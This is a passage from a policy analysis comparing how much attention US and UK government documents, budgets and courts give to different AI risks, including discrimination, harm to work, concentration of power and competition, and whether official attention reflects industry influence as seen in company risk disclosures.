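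Victims can still sue, and one man has sued the software company Workday, accusing it of screening out applicants over 40. But few such cases progress far. *Visible to the Court* found 135 federal court opinions on AI and intellectual property but only 22 on discrimination and civil rights. Many AI cases end over arbitration clauses or over whether the person has a right to sue, before a judge considers what the software did. The paper also suggests that having to prove intent is an obstacle. That is true of constitutional claims, but employment law allows claims based on effects alone. Rejected applicants also usually can't afford lawyers, unlike most publishers whose books a developer has copied.

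Comparing the budgets of AI safety institutes and equality bodies gives opposite results in Britain and the United States. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI safety institute, nearly six times the annual budget of its Equality and Human Rights Commission, which is about £17 million. In the United States, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American safety institute in 2024, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had about $455 million. Neither comparison shows much about AI, because both equality bodies spend most of their money on cases that don't involve software. The EEOC would have matched the institute by devoting 2.2% of its budget to AI. A better comparison would use spending on AI discrimination alone, which equality bodies don't normally publish.

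### Which concerns look neglected

Harm to people's work has the strongest case for more government attention on this evidence. Federal documents rarely mention it and almost never discuss it in detail, the public ranks it high, and experts think it could be very harmful even with precautions. Only the incident databases suggest otherwise, and they measure it poorly. Concentration of power is a close second. Experts place it among the five most severe risks, the public ranked preventing it high among its aims in the study by Moreira and colleagues, and only one federal document covers it in detail. However, existing antitrust law covers part of the problem.

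The evidence that governments neglect discrimination is more mixed. It looks neglected when coverage is compared with incidents, and much more neglected when judged by enforcement. But the federal documents that mention it are unusually detailed, and experts did not rank it among the five most severe risks. Governments' failure to maintain and enforce their rules seems to be a bigger problem than a lack of rules. Colorado and the European Union's Digital Omnibus are examples of rules being delayed, weakened or no longer enforced, which a count of documents barely captures.

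Only the record of incidents clearly suggests that fraud and other misuse have been neglected. Companies and researchers seem to have overlooked addiction, but it isn't obvious that governments have. Loss of control gets little space in the federal documents, but there were too few incidents before 2026 to tell from recorded harm whether that was neglect.

### Do any of the counts point to industry?

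These counts record what documents cover, but not who advised the people writing them. *Brainrot* partly blames industry, arguing that companies have little reason to discourage heavy use and that academics follow companies' interests, but it says its list of causes rests largely on its authors' perception.

Comparing official documents with company filings is the nearest thing to a test of whether governments learned about risks mainly from companies. If they did, official documents should rarely cover risks that companies don't disclose. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that must tell American investors about serious risks. The companies had disclosed the relevant kind of risk, either before the incident or in their next filing, for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and concentration of power.

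Federal documents fit this pattern on concentration of power but not on disinformation and surveillance. Companies almost never mention that second category to investors, but 130 of the documents (19%) discuss it. Officials evidently learn about at least some risks from sources other than companies. The match on concentration of power is also weak evidence of industry influence, because companies and governments may both avoid the subject for lack of an agreed way to measure it.

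Competition is the other suggestive case, because it is among the most frequently mentioned risks in the federal documents and companies often cite competition with China. But fewer than one in five of the documents that mention it offer detailed measures. The category is meant to cover the danger that a race makes AI less safe, but the model tends to mark risks as covered when they are not, so some of these documents may say only that America should win the race.
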